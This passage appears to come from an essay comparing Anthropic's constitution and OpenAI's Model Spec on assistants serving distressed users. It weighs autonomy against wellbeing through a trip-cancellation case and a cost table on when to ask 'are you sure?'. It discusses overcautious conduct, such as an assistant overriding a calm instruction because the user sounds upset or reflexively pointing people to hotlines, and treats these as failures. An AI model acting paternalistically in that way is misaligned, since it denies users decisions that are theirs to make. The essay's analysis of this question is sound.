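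The constitution gives the example of a user who says their boss will fire them if they can't fix some code. Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it", which leaves the decision to Claude's judgement, within limits. Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing and should not encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. But it should also respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is ambiguous. The constitution calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

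OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its *Model Spec*. The 2025 version said that the company aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. The company reorganised the document in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

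Supporting this kind of agency takes more than leaving people alone. An assistant that cancelled the trip on command would respect the traveller's autonomy in one sense, but telling her about the refunds first would better support her ability to choose. The new version also has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's beliefs about what people prefer. An assistant faces the same problem when deciding what to store after an outburst.

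The companies seem to worry about different mistakes with distressed users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to professional care when appropriate. The company says this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The constitution warns against a rule that would always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, because a model trained on it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. OpenAI doesn't propose such a rule, so the two positions are compatible. But a model can fail someone by missing a crisis or by giving a hotline number to someone who wanted to talk about her divorce, and training against one failure can easily produce the other.

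Neither document makes clear what a model should do when respect for a user's wishes conflicts with concern for her wellbeing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

In a harder case, the traveller told her assistant last month to make her wait a day before cancelling anything, because she always regrets what she does when anxious. Tonight she tells it to forget that and cancel the trip. Her earlier instruction was about exactly this situation, so it should count for a lot. The assistant could remind her of it and hold off on cancelling the non-refundable flights. But if she adds that her mother is in hospital, she has a reason she didn't anticipate when she gave the instruction, and making her wait would be cruel.

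### Is it paternalistic to interpret emotions?

If an assistant ignores a user's instructions because she sounds upset, she can rightly object that it should not judge whether she means what she says. Asking her a question leaves the decision with her, although it still treats her differently from a calm user who typed the same words.

An assistant could avoid that by asking everyone, and sometimes it should. Suppose 100 people ask it to cancel a trip, with the same costs as before. The next day, 95 percent of the 90 who were calm will still want to cancel, compared with 70 percent of the 10 who were distressed.

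| Policy | Total cost if 95% of calm users' wishes last | Total cost if 85% last |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel at once for everyone | 75 | 165 |
| Ask only distressed users | 55 | 145 |
| Ask everyone | 100 | 100 |

It is better to ask only distressed users whether they are sure if calm users nearly always are. If calm users also change their minds fairly often, it is better to ask everyone, and the assistant doesn't need to read anyone's emotions. Emotion should affect the decision to ask only if it moves the probability that the user is sure across the threshold for asking. The more serious the mistake, the higher that threshold, so the assistant should probably ask everyone before doing something like deleting an account. A uniform rule would also keep a system that had learned to discount women's anger from asking women "are you sure?" more often than men.

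Ignoring emotion clearly wastes information, whether or not it is also cold. A programmer who says that his boss will fire him has revealed that he has a deadline and can't risk another failure. The assistant should probably give him a small, safe fix tonight and leave the elegant rewrite for later. It can use his emotion as information in this way without expressing sympathy or adopting a warm tone.

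Whether a neutral reply is also unkind depends on the person. Some people want company more than an answer, and for them legitimate comfort is most of the help. The programmer may prefer working code. A short acknowledgement such as "That sounds stressful, so let's get it running first" would suit many people in his position, and nothing in the Oxford experiments counts against it as long as he gets the same code he would have got without it.
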